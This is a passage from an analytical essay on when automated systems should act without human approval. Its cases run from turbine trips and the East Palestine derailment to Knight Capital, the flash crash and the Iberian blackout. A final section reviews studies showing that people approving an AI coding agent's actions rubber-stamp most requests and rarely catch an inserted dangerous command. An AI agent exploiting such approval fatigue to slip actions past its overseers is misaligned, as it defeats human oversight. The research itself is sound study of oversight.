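The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. The sensors often count teeth on the same wheel, and if a technician enters the wrong number of teeth for all three circuits, all three will give the same wrong speed. Voting between sensors also doesn't help if a steam valve sticks. Taylor and Smith list sticking valves, solenoid valves and electronic cards among the leading causes of failure in overspeed protection, and the standard for steam turbines requires at least two solenoid valves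 for this reason.

A trip therefore removes people from the decision but still relies on them to maintain it. Taylor and Smith describe a mechanical trip that was assembled wrongly but appeared to work for years. In one of their tests, adding a common electrical component to protect relay contacts raised a solenoid valve's response time from about 140 to 220 milliseconds, a difference no operator would notice by watching. Yet in 2009 Taylor and Smith knew of no plant with instruments to measure the response time of its whole system. According to Digital Refining, the fifth edition of API 670 provides for measuring and recording this time when the turbine enters service and at later tests, but only if the buyer specifies it. A plant's trip may thus meet the 40-millisecond limit on paper without the staff knowing how long it would actually take to cut off the turbine's steam.

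### What happens to an early warning

With predictive maintenance, there is usually plenty of time to act before a machine fails, but the organisation uses it up. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how this happens in two case studies, at a German car manufacturer and a pump manufacturer.

The car manufacturer's chassis division, with about 1,500 staff, was introducing software that issued a warning when sensor readings broke set rules. Staff had written the rules from experience, and the project team expected machine learning to replace this work. Herrmann's account draws on company documents and interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner.

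Each warning went to a plant operator, who had to walk to the equipment and inspect it. Many warnings were false, so operators collected several and decided which were urgent enough to check immediately. This was a reasonable use of their time, but it meant some genuine warnings waited behind false ones. An operator who found a possible fault might then have to consult specialists, find a repair team and negotiate a time to stop the equipment. If the diagnosis was unclear, the question went to a meeting.

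Some of this delay was deliberate. In Herrmann's example, a team decides to leave a doubtful part in place until repair work already planned for the weekend, and meanwhile buys the replacement and stores it next to the machine. This may well be the best response, since it avoids stopping production twice, but it would score as a failure on a measure of how quickly staff act on predictions.

People at the plant also disagreed about who should be allowed to change the warnings. Middle managers considered giving this power to a few "key users", partly because they feared other employees would adjust the software to give themselves less maintenance work. Plant operators objected that the key users would be too far from the machines to know which warnings made sense. Until a company decides who has this power, perhaps nobody will feel entitled to dismiss a mistaken warning or stop production for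 a valid one.

At the pump manufacturer, a customer-service team monitors pumps at customers' sites. One part of the software applies fixed thresholds, and another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns that the thresholds miss. An unusual pattern may be a serious fault or just a rare form of normal running, and the software can't distinguish the two. Data analysts work out which readings caused the alert, technicians judge what those readings mean for the pump, and the team often consults the customer before anyone acts. When the team understands a new pattern, it adds a rule to the threshold software. The next alert of that kind then includes a reason that a technician can read, so the team has to do the slow diagnosis only once.

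Herrmann and a colleague, Pfeiffer, call their lesson from this work "keeping the organization in the loop". A company should decide in advance who may accept, reject or postpone a warning, and give those people time to check it. An operator who overrides an alert should make sure the service team can understand why. Staff should record what they found so that others can correct the rules, and should test changes before making them permanent. Herrmann also suggests that employees decide what they would do before looking at the software's proposal, which may protect them from automation bias.

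Four interviews can show which steps take time but not how long each one takes, and Herrmann presents several of the arrangements as options that staff discussed, not as tested practice. The cases therefore provide stronger evidence that delays arise between people than that any particular remedy shortens them.

### The bearing at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 carrying hazardous materials. The fire led to a five-day evacuation affecting about 2,100 residents. The railway had both an early alert and a late one, and the timing of each is on record.

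The detectors beside the track compared each bearing's temperature with that of the surrounding air. The system used thresholds and simple rules, not a learned model. If a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the air, the system sent a critical alarm to a monitoring desk and, by radio, straight to the train's crew. Lesser alerts, which went only to the desk, covered bearings more than 170°F hotter than the air, bearings much hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and suspicious trends or jumps in temperature between detectors.

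| Time | Place | Bearing temperature above the air | Who received a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 to 7:13 pm | Eight detectors | 21 to 44°F | Nobody |
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | Nobody |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | The desk |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | No detector; a security camera filmed the bearing glowing | Nobody |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | The crew and the desk |

One analyst staffed the desk for the railway's entire network, working a 12-hour shift from home. When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with critical alarms on three other trains and did not notice it. Another security camera had filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing at Salem, but the railway could not access either camera's footage at the time.

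Noticing the alert might not have been enough. The railway's procedure for that type of alert called for the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. It set no deadline for these steps and did not require anyone to stop the train. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that if the alert had required the crew to stop and inspect the train, they might have found the failing bearing in time. The agency named the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing causes, and found that the detectors had worked as designed.

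The final detector measured the bearing at 8:52:45. The crew heard the alarm at 8:53:19, while the engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and the train recorded the derailment at 8:54:23. The crew therefore had about a minute to respond. Their train was more than a mile and a half long and was still travelling at 42 miles an hour when it derailed.

Taken alone, that minute is a clear example of the latency argument, but counting from Salem, there were about 40 minutes. If the analyst had called ten minutes after the alert, the crew would still have had half an hour to stop. An automatic brake connected to the last detector would have saved the 34 seconds before the alarm reached the crew, plus their reaction time, but it is unclear whether that would have prevented the derailment.

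A better prediction would not necessarily have helped either, because the software had already flagged the bearing at Salem. A learned model that flagged it with greater confidence would have sent its alert to the same busy analyst, under the same procedure.

Whether the railway should have stopped a train for every such alert depends on how many were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stop and inspection costs $10,000 and a derailment $50 million. If an inspection always finds the fault, the break-even calculation from the pump example shows that stopping is worthwhile when more than one alert in 5,000 would otherwise end in a derailment. A railway could use its records to work out in advance whether its alerts meet that threshold and write the answer into its procedures, which would leave the analyst much less to decide.

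After the accident, the six largest railways promised to stop trains for any bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature and to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune judged that neither promise would have changed the outcome. The Salem reading was well below 170°F, and an average of 15 miles still allows gaps like the 19 miles between Salem and East Palestine. A strict 15-mile maximum might have been more effective. New Waterford, where the camera filmed the bearing glowing, is about 15 miles beyond Salem, and a detector there could have warned the crew some seven minutes before the failure.

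After another Norfolk Southern train, 14M10, derailed, the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, identified problems with the desk's procedures and the crew's performance, as well as a miswired detector. It also found that no federal regulations covered how railways set their detectors' thresholds, maintained the equipment or trained the staff who used it.

### Software that orders, slows or stops

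If people waste the time that a forecast gives them, a company might want the software to arrange the repair itself. Some of Herrmann's interviewees imagined a system that would propose a solution, find a time for the repair, assign staff, order the parts and check the result, while a supervisor approved each step. They expected this in the future, on the assumption that nearly every warning would be right. At both companies, people still decided how to respond to the warnings.

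The assumption matters because if the plant ordered a part at every alarm from the "99% accurate" model in the last section, it would buy 11 or 12 for each one it needed. That would be acceptable for a cheap filter, but somebody should check the diagnosis before the plant orders a gearbox that takes months to build, and the check would take a tiny fraction of the delivery time. Automatic ordering may still save clerical work, but that is an argument about cost, and it is no stronger if people are slow.

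The supervisor also seems likely to contribute little, despite counting as a human in the loop. Plant operators told Herrmann that a person overseeing a series of robot workstations would lack the experience that comes from looking after each machine every day. Herrmann adds that approving a long stream of steps is monotonous and may lead people to trust the software too much.

Reducing a machine's load or stopping it takes effect at once, so speed can matter more. Systems that stop a machine at a fixed limit have a long engineering record, with a published standard, known response times for each component, and known ways of failing. That record doesn't cover a learned model that stops a machine based on a forecast. The model may respond just as quickly, but its evidence is indirect, and three sensors feeding one model don't provide three independent checks if the model itself is wrong. A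 buyer should therefore judge a supplier's claim that the model is fast separately from the claim that it should control the machine. The second claim needs a count of real and false stops at plants like the buyer's own.

### Which maintenance decisions are too fast

The argument that people are too slow holds for overspeed and for other failures where damage follows within seconds of a clear signal. No change to staffing or procedures would let a person stop a turbine in time, and the measurement is reliable enough to act on. Engineers accepted this long before machine learning, so it is weak evidence for giving predictive models new powers.

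The second premise of the argument is false for repairs that a plant can plan over days or weeks. A person has time to respond, and much of the response consists of choices about production, spare parts and staff that can't be made from a vibration reading alone.

The hard cases lie between these, where a fault develops over minutes or an hour. That is long enough for a person to respond, but only if they receive the warning and have authority to act on it. Often the easiest step to automate is delivering the warning. At Salem, the software could have sent its alert to the train's crew as well as the desk, as it already did with critical alarms. Crews would have received more false alarms, but a person would still have decided whether to stop. If tests showed that crews or operators still responded too late, the company would have a much better case for an automatic stop, because it would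 have ruled out the delays it had created itself.

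## Where do machines already act alone, and with what results?

Turbine trips are one of several automatic systems that act without human approval. Cars brake automatically, fighter aircraft pull out of dives, and implanted defibrillators shock patients' hearts. In all three cases the person is often too slow to act, and a pilot or patient may be unconscious. As the pump example showed, that alone doesn't justify automation, so it matters how much harm these systems prevent and how much they cause by acting when they shouldn't.

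### Cars that brake by themselves

An automatic emergency braking system tracks the vehicle ahead by radar or camera and divides the gap by the closing speed to estimate the time to a collision. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, will hit it in 1.3 seconds at that speed. Most systems warn the driver first and brake if she does too little.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). Cars that only warned their drivers ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically hit it 50% less often. In the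 simulation that Inagaki reported, a warning alone also prevented fewer accidents than braking.

However, other drivers ran into the back of cars with both features 20% more often. If cars without the features were equally likely to hit and to be hit, adding them would turn 100 crashes of each kind into 50 and 120. The total would fall from 200 to 170, a clear gain, but at 15% much smaller than the headline 50%. Crash reports can't show how many of the extra collisions followed needless braking, since a necessary hard stop also surprises the driver behind.

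Automatic braking sometimes happens needlessly. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking, some of it at motorway speeds. The complaints don't show how often needless braking happens, because they concerned the cars' driver-assistance features more broadly and most drivers who experience a false stop probably never report it.

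### Fighter aircraft that pull up

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When there is barely enough room left to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

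The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and only third to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost any pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. A false activation causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, and the pilot can override it.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft went into a supersonic dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond, and the aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it up. By 2019, when its developers received the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, the system was credited with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft. This count has no comparison group, but it is still fairly convincing because investigators can use flight recordings to check in each case whether the aircraft would have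 hit the ground.

### Defibrillators that shock the heart

An implanted defibrillator measures the time between heartbeats through a wire in the heart. If the heart beats faster than a set limit for a set time, the device gives a shock, sometimes after first trying to correct the rhythm with rapid small pulses. It is mainly meant to treat ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The patient collapses within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without a shock.

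Moss and colleagues tested the device in a randomised trial, MADIT-II, published in 2002. It covered 1,232 patients whose hearts were badly weakened after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 19.8% of those given conventional treatment died, compared with 14.2% of those who also received a defibrillator. The device therefore prevented one death for every 18 patients who received it.

The device also often gave shocks that patients did not need. Daubert and colleagues (2008) examined the shocks in the same trial and found that 11.5% of patients with a defibrillator had received at least one inappropriate shock, and that 31% of all shock episodes were inappropriate. The usual cause was a fast but less dangerous rhythm starting in the upper chambers of the heart. These shocks are painful and frightening, and patients are normally awake for them.

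A later trial, MADIT-RIT (Moss and colleagues, 2012), tested whether the devices were acting too soon. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. The conventional setting treated heart rates of 170 or more after a delay of 2.5 seconds or less. The second treated only rates of 200 or more. The third waited 60 seconds at rates from 170 to 199, 12 seconds at rates from 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at rates of 250 or more.

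| Setting | Patients who received inappropriate treatment | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20% | 6.6% |
| Treats only very fast rhythms | 4% | 3.2% |
| Longer delays | 5% | 4.9% |

Treatment here includes the small pulses as well as shocks, and patients were in the trial for 1.4 years on average. The fall in deaths was statistically significant for the second setting but not quite significant for the third.

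Many fast heart rhythms stop without help, so a device that waits avoids treating them. Waiting adds little risk if the delay is longest where the danger is least urgent. Here the machine had time to spare and made better decisions by using some of it, so a machine that replaces people because they are slow does not always need to act as fast as it can.

| | Time in which to act | What triggers it | Cost of a false action | Measured benefit |
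|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | About a second or two | Short time to collision | Possible crash from behind | 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Seconds or less | Barely enough room to pull up | Brief unwanted climb | Eight pilots saved by 2019 |
| Defibrillator | Seconds to minutes | Fast heart rate that persists | Painful shock | Deaths cut from 19.8% to 14.2% |

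### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automatic systems have also done great damage before anyone could stop them. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

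In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on eight servers to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

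Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. So when orders for the new programme reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent staff the first warnings, 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had about an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything.

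In the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

People were on the loop throughout. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the start of trading, but could not tell where they came from because the account also held positions from other sources. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where that code was working. Those servers then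 began running Power Peg too.

A rule that a person must approve every trade would have been useless at almost 1,500 trades a second. The SEC points out that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. An automatic limit could have prevented it too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second. Even a $100 million limit, loose enough to avoid most false alarms, would have stopped the router in under a minute.

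### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC's official inquiry, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. No software had malfunctioned in the way Knight's later did.

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. An earlier sale of that size had taken the firm more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and software that took account of price and time. This time it used an algorithm that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

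After the first few minutes, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. These trades added to volume, which is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. For example, if volume was 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If the trading firms then doubled the volume by selling to each other, the algorithm would sell 18,000, although no new investor had arrived to buy them. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the inquiry, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

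At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. It acts when waiting orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range. During the pause some of the pressure to sell eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the algorithm that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, so the recovery did not depend on switching it off. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, but one episode can't prove it.

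Five seconds is too short for a committee to discuss anything or for most traders to understand what has happened. One machine paused the others under a rule that people had written earlier. A later advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Pausing one market did not protect the rest. Many firms that normally buy and sell individual shares had software that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but when many did it together, hardly anyone was left to buy, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The SEC afterwards approved a shared halt, under which no firm withdraws while the others keep trading. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that every US exchange had to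 stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

### Was the Iberian grid too slow?

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. The official inquiry found that it was the first European blackout caused by a cascade of excessive voltage. Its findings seem to support the argument that people are too slow, because some important controls were manual and operators had no time to use them.

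Grid operators keep voltage within limits partly by managing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. One such device is the *shunt reactor*, a large coil that operators can connect or disconnect. Generators can also absorb reactive power, but they stop doing so when they disconnect from the grid.

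Shortly after noon, the voltage and power flows on the grid began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, which also raised the voltage. While the voltage was low, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are used to lower it. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and at 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe's grid. Operators had less than a minute and a half after the voltage started climbing before nothing they did could have helped.

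The inquiry convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, classed some controls as manual and others as automatic. The table combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Control | Manual or automatic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Manual | About 58% of capacity was connected at 12:32; operators could not connect the rest in time |
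| Reconnecting power lines | Manual | Calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage |
| Large conventional power stations | Automatic | Several often absorbed less reactive power than required |
| Many wind and solar plants | Automatic, but in fixed proportion to output | Absorbed less as their output fell, whatever the voltage |
| Plants' overvoltage protection | Automatic | Disconnected plants, some of them too early |
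| Emergency disconnection of customers | Automatic | Worked as designed but could not stop the collapse |

People were too slow to connect the reactors. The inquiry recommends connecting them automatically, and its simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that reactors are unsuited to replace the continuous adjustment that generators should have supplied. It has an interest in blaming the generators, since it was responsible for the reactors. But the inquiry found that the generators' voltage control was inadequate, so both explanations may be right.

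The rest of the table doesn't support the latency argument. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the Granada transformer disconnected while the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts. That is well under Spain's upper limit of 435. The transformer's protection acted in a fraction of a second. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage up for the next plant. If the protection had been slower, or set to trip at a higher voltage, some plants would have stayed connected and the voltage might have risen less.

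The emergency disconnection of customers was also fast, but it was designed to restore the balance when generators fail and there is too little power, not to lower high voltage.

Operators also could not see in real time how far generators were falling short on reactive power, pv magazine reports. The voltage had varied noticeably since about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. If operators had seen the shortfall, they might have connected more reactors or requested another power station during the morning, when they still had time. As with the railway bearing at East Palestine, how long people had to act depends on whether one counts from the first signs of trouble or from the final emergency.

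### When a rival sets the deadline

In war, trading and computer security, a faster opponent can shorten the time available for a decision, whereas a pump doesn't fail sooner because a neighbouring plant has automated its maintenance. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that if an opponent's machines observe, decide and act without human approval, a side that keeps a person at the "decide" step will always be slower, so approval becomes a disadvantage as well as a safeguard. The piece applies this argument to a limited class of decisions and treats computer security as the easiest test case because mistakes there are less likely to kill people.

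CrowdStrike, which sells automatic defences, measures how long an intruder who has broken into one computer takes to reach another on the same network. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. The company benefits from alarming figures, but it also sees a great many intrusions. An analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate and disconnect a computer could stop the average intruder but not the fastest.

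That assumes somebody has noticed the intruder. *M-Trends 2025*, a report from Google's security firm Mandiant, found that in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. The two companies studied different sets of victims and measured different things. Still, if detection takes days, removing a ten-minute approval step will help very little. The approval step may start to matter once detection is faster.

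Attackers are also getting faster at using newly published weaknesses in software. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time from publication to the first observed attack fell from about a year in 2021 to a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. The tracker's projection of one minute by 2028 is an extrapolation, but AI systems that can find and exploit weaknesses by themselves make a further fall plausible.

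Disconnecting a suspect computer, called *containment*, interrupts the attack and affects only one machine, which someone can reconnect an hour later. The pump calculation gives a rough test for cases where no person could act in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that letting an intrusion spread costs $500,000. If disconnecting a laptop costs $200 in lost work, automatic containment is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 2,500 is real. If disconnecting a hospital's records server costs $100,000, more than one alarm in five has to be real, so the server needs a different rule from the laptop.

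Once the defender has cut off the intruder, the other responses can wait for a person, whether that means working out who sent the intruder, restoring damaged files or striking back. Speed is a particularly poor reason to automate retaliation, because attackers often work through other people's computers.

Installing a software repair is a harder case, because the defender may have only hours but a bad repair can disable the systems it is meant to protect. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, of a kind it distributed quickly to keep up with new attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Installing the update on a small group of computers first would have revealed the fault, but would have meant some delay for the others.

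Security systems, unlike systems that monitor pumps for faults, face opponents who can exploit an automatic response. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out every employee by entering wrong passwords on purpose. An attacker can also trigger a containment system that disconnects servers that show signs of an attack. The share of alarms that are real may therefore fall after an organisation installs the system, and tests against past attacks won't reveal this.

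Rivals can also be slowed down together, as happened in the flash crash. Trading firms had automated to beat each other, and none could slow down alone without losing out to the rest, so the exchange slowed them all at the same time. This remedy requires someone with authority over every competitor, as an exchange has. A company can't impose a pause on a hacker who is attacking it, so the case for automatic containment is much stronger there.

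### What separates the successes from the failures

| System | Task | Testing | Can someone undo the action? | Can one error spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Brake for an obstacle | Track tests, then crash data | Yes, unless another car hits it first | To the car behind |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Pull up | Long flight-test programme | Yes | Hardly |
| Defibrillator | Correct a dangerous rhythm | Randomised trials | No | No, it affects one patient |
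| Knight's order router | Send orders in many stocks | Old code not retested after a change | Only by trading again, at a loss | Across 154 stocks |
| 2010 selling algorithm | Sell a share of recent volume | Unclear | Only by buying back | Through the whole market |
| Iberian plants' protection | Disconnect at high voltage | Some settings did not match the rules | Yes, but too late to help | Across two countries |

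A narrow task does not guarantee a good result. The selling algorithm followed one rule and the overvoltage protection responded to one measurement, so their tasks were at least as narrow as emergency braking. Reversibility doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, since nobody can undo a shock to the heart.

Spread separates them much better. When a defibrillator gives a needless shock, it doesn't make other patients' devices more likely to do the same. When a solar plant disconnects, it raises the voltage at its neighbours. A simple model shows why this matters. If each action triggers an average of *k* further actions, then one initial action leads to a total of:

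1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1

When *k* is 0.5, one error becomes two. At 0.9 it becomes ten, and at 1 or above nothing in the model stops the growth. In Spain, *k* was low while the voltage had room to rise, but it increased as the grid approached its limits. A protective device that was harmless on most days could therefore be disastrous on a day when the grid was near those limits. Testing each device by itself would not have revealed this.

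Knight's fault spread more simply, because its router repeated the same mistake millions of times with no cap on the total to stop it. Ground-collision avoidance has a natural cap because it returns control to the pilot after one manoeuvre, but someone has to build a cap into a trading router.

Testing under realistic conditions also matters, but the evidence is weaker because investigators look for missing tests after a disaster and seldom after a success. The cases have a similar bias. Knight is famous because it lost $460 million, while a broker whose limit stopped a faulty router after ten seconds would not have prompted a public order. Three successes and three failures therefore don't mean that automatic systems fail half the time. The defibrillator trials can give error rates because researchers followed every patient, including those whose device never fired. Estimating a comparable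 rate for trading software or grid protection would require a record of every activation and every time the system should have acted but didn't.

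## What if there are too many decisions to review?

A person can fall behind even with plenty of time for each decision, like the hotline worker who had time for forty calls but received sixty. Suppose a company's software proposes refunds, and staff must approve each one before the money goes out. No refund is urgent, but the software sends 100 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check. That is 200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 reviewers.

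The share of the reviewers' time that this work takes up is their *utilisation*:

utilisation = requests per hour × hours per review / number of reviewers

If 100 requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to review, the ratio of work to capacity with three reviewers is 100 × (2/60) / 3, or 1.11. Any ratio above 1 means that work arrives faster than people can finish it. Three reviewers can check 90 requests an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait nearly an hour.

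A fourth reviewer brings utilisation down to 0.83, but some requests still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), then:

mean wait = chance that every reviewer is busy / (requests they can check per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

The chance that every reviewer is busy is 0.66 with four reviewers and 0.33 with five, according to Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering.

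| Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.11 | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 0.83 | About 2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.67 | About 24 seconds |

Three reviewers could also clear the queue by spending less time on each request. If they took 90 seconds instead of two minutes, utilisation would fall to 0.83 and the mean wait to about two minutes, much the same as if the company had hired a fourth reviewer. The queue figures wouldn't show what the reviewers had stopped checking. If they saved the 30 seconds by no longer opening the customer's order, they might approve refunds for goods that nobody bought. At ten seconds a request, a single reviewer could approve all 100 of an hour's requests in about 17 minutes.

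### Warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. Prescribing software warns a doctor when a drug may be unsafe for a patient, and the doctor can override the warning. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 such warnings and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the warnings.

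The averages hide a large difference between types of warning:

| Warning about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. A hospital with these figures could make its allergy warnings more selective, and would need to find out why doctors dismiss the kidney warnings.

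People tend to pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them, a pattern called *alert fatigue*. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Visits with many reminders may also involve more complicated patients, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

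An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out many steps by itself, such as reading files, running commands and changing code. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are willing to say no in other circumstances.

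Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A *classifier*, a model that labels each action as safe or dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

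The company ran this study itself and published it to support a change to its product. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, ordinary users could catch dangerous commands three times as often as the testers' 13.6% and still miss most of them.

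Developers reported similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions this way, although an action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as by deleting data. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

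Some requests are also hard to judge no matter how long a person looks at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the request included too little information for them to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do to the user's files.

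Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. People who missed the defects were often highly confident, because they had run only generic checks or misread evidence of the fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the display a success.

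### More reviewers

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue and gives each person fewer requests, but the share of harmless requests stays the same. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, expanding the team from three reviewers to five still leaves each reviewer approving long runs of harmless requests.

Reviewers also disagree. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians graded the urgency of readings from patients monitored at home. On average, two clinicians gave the same grade 59.7% of the time. Clinicians who regraded their own earlier cases matched their first grade 75.8% of the time. Extra staff would review the cases faster, but a patient's grade would still depend partly on who graded it.

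### Checking a random sample

Instead of checking every refund, the company could check 5% of them at random. If *p* is the share of refunds that are wrong and *n* the number checked, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of refunds are wrong, the company has to check 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At five checks an hour, that takes about 60 hours. By then the software will have paid about 6,000 refunds, about 60 of them wrong, and reviewers will have seen about three of those 60.

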